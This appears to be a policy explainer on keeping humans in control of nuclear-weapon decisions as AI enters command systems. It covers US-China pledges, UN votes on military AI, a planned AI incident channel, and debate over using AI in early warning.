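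In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control at the White House, describes this in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* as the same sentence appearing in two accounts of a meeting, rather than an agreement. He still counts that as a win, given how little China usually says about nuclear policy.

The governments probably gave up little by making these promises. Chris McGuire, another former official, recalls proposing such a pledge at the White House in 2021 and finding Defense Department staff puzzled that anyone would want to automate the decision. But an experiment in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) suggests why some governments might. It gave British members of parliament and the public a scenario in which Russia invaded Estonia and threatened a nuclear attack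 on countries that came to help. Participants found the threat more credible, and were more willing to back down, when Russia had automated it. A state that wanted to coerce its rivals could therefore have a reason to break the promise, or pretend to have broken it. Outsiders would struggle to check whether it had, because satellites cannot observe software.

### Votes at the United Nations

In 2025, Mexico and other countries proposed a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems. NHK's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems* (2025) reports their concern that technical faults could lead to accidental nuclear use. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* reports that the General Assembly later adopted it. Pravda.Ru claims that no nuclear-armed state supported the resolution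 and that these states objected to vague wording. Pravda.Ru is weak evidence of how states voted, and not supporting the resolution could mean abstaining or voting against it.

Nuclear-armed states can object to a resolution and still accept its main principle. In October 2026, India told a UN committee that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons and that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions".

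UN votes on military AI show which states resist rules on it. In 2024 only Russia and North Korea opposed a committee text on responsible military AI, which passed by 165 votes to 2 with six abstentions, according to the United Nations. Two years later 163 states backed negotiations on autonomous weapons, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against. Four of these five opponents have nuclear weapons, though the resolution was not about nuclear warning.

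### Washington and Beijing since September 2026

After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The two governments also used different terms, as Washington prefers "super intelligence".

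The planned US-China AI incident channel could matter for nuclear warning. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that experts in both countries warned about AI interfering with a nuclear command network. The affected government might have only minutes to judge whether its rival had attacked. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American research group, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that news of such an incident should quickly reach both leaders.

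Much depends on details that the governments had not publicly settled by mid-November. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor who asked what counts as an "incident" and who would be at each end. The experts VOA interviewed mostly discussed escaped AI agents and cyberattacks. A warning program mistaking sunlight for a missile might not count as an incident, and a government might be reluctant to report such an error.

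Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement he described covers more than nuclear weapons, but this is one American official's description, and no agreed text seems to be public.

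At the same summit, Trump, Xi and Putin promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026) reports that the declaration set no date and contained no arms-control commitments. The dialogue could still be useful, because China has long resisted formal nuclear talks and launch notices would be a modest first topic.

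### Does human control cover the assessment?

A president could keep all of these promises about launch and still start a war because of a software error. If software falsely reports an attack, officers pass on the report, and the president orders retaliation, a human has still made the decision. Even the 2022 wording on "informing" the president may add little if the human in the loop is an officer who accepts whatever the computer reports.

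One response is to keep AI out of nuclear command systems altogether, and *Latin America's Long Game* (Anduiza, 2026) describes a regional campaign to do this. McGuire considers "no AI" in these systems "profoundly wrong", because he expects AI to be hugely beneficial in early warning and thinks the limit should apply to the decision to use weapons. *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025) also argues that AI could recognise patterns faster and give leaders more time to decide and de-escalate. Shanahan lists better early warning among AI's possible stabilising effects, but thinks the risks would outweigh the benefits if AI greatly shortened nuclear decisions or reduced the human role in them.

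The argument that automation is stabilising is strongest for recognising missiles and finding faults, where engineers can test software against real events. It is much weaker for judging intentions because, as Messmer herself warns, nuclear crises provide little data to learn from. A complete ban would therefore remove useful tools, while a promise that covers only launch decisions would leave the riskiest use, judging intentions, unregulated.

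As a middle option, Shanahan wants American security leaders to require disclosure whenever generative AI has contributed to assessments that support nuclear options. He also wants leaders to know what part any AI played in the advice they receive. Disclosure would cost little money and would not slow the sensors. But a president who learns of AI's role during a three-minute decision could do little with that information, so officials would have to explain the software's known errors well before any alarm.
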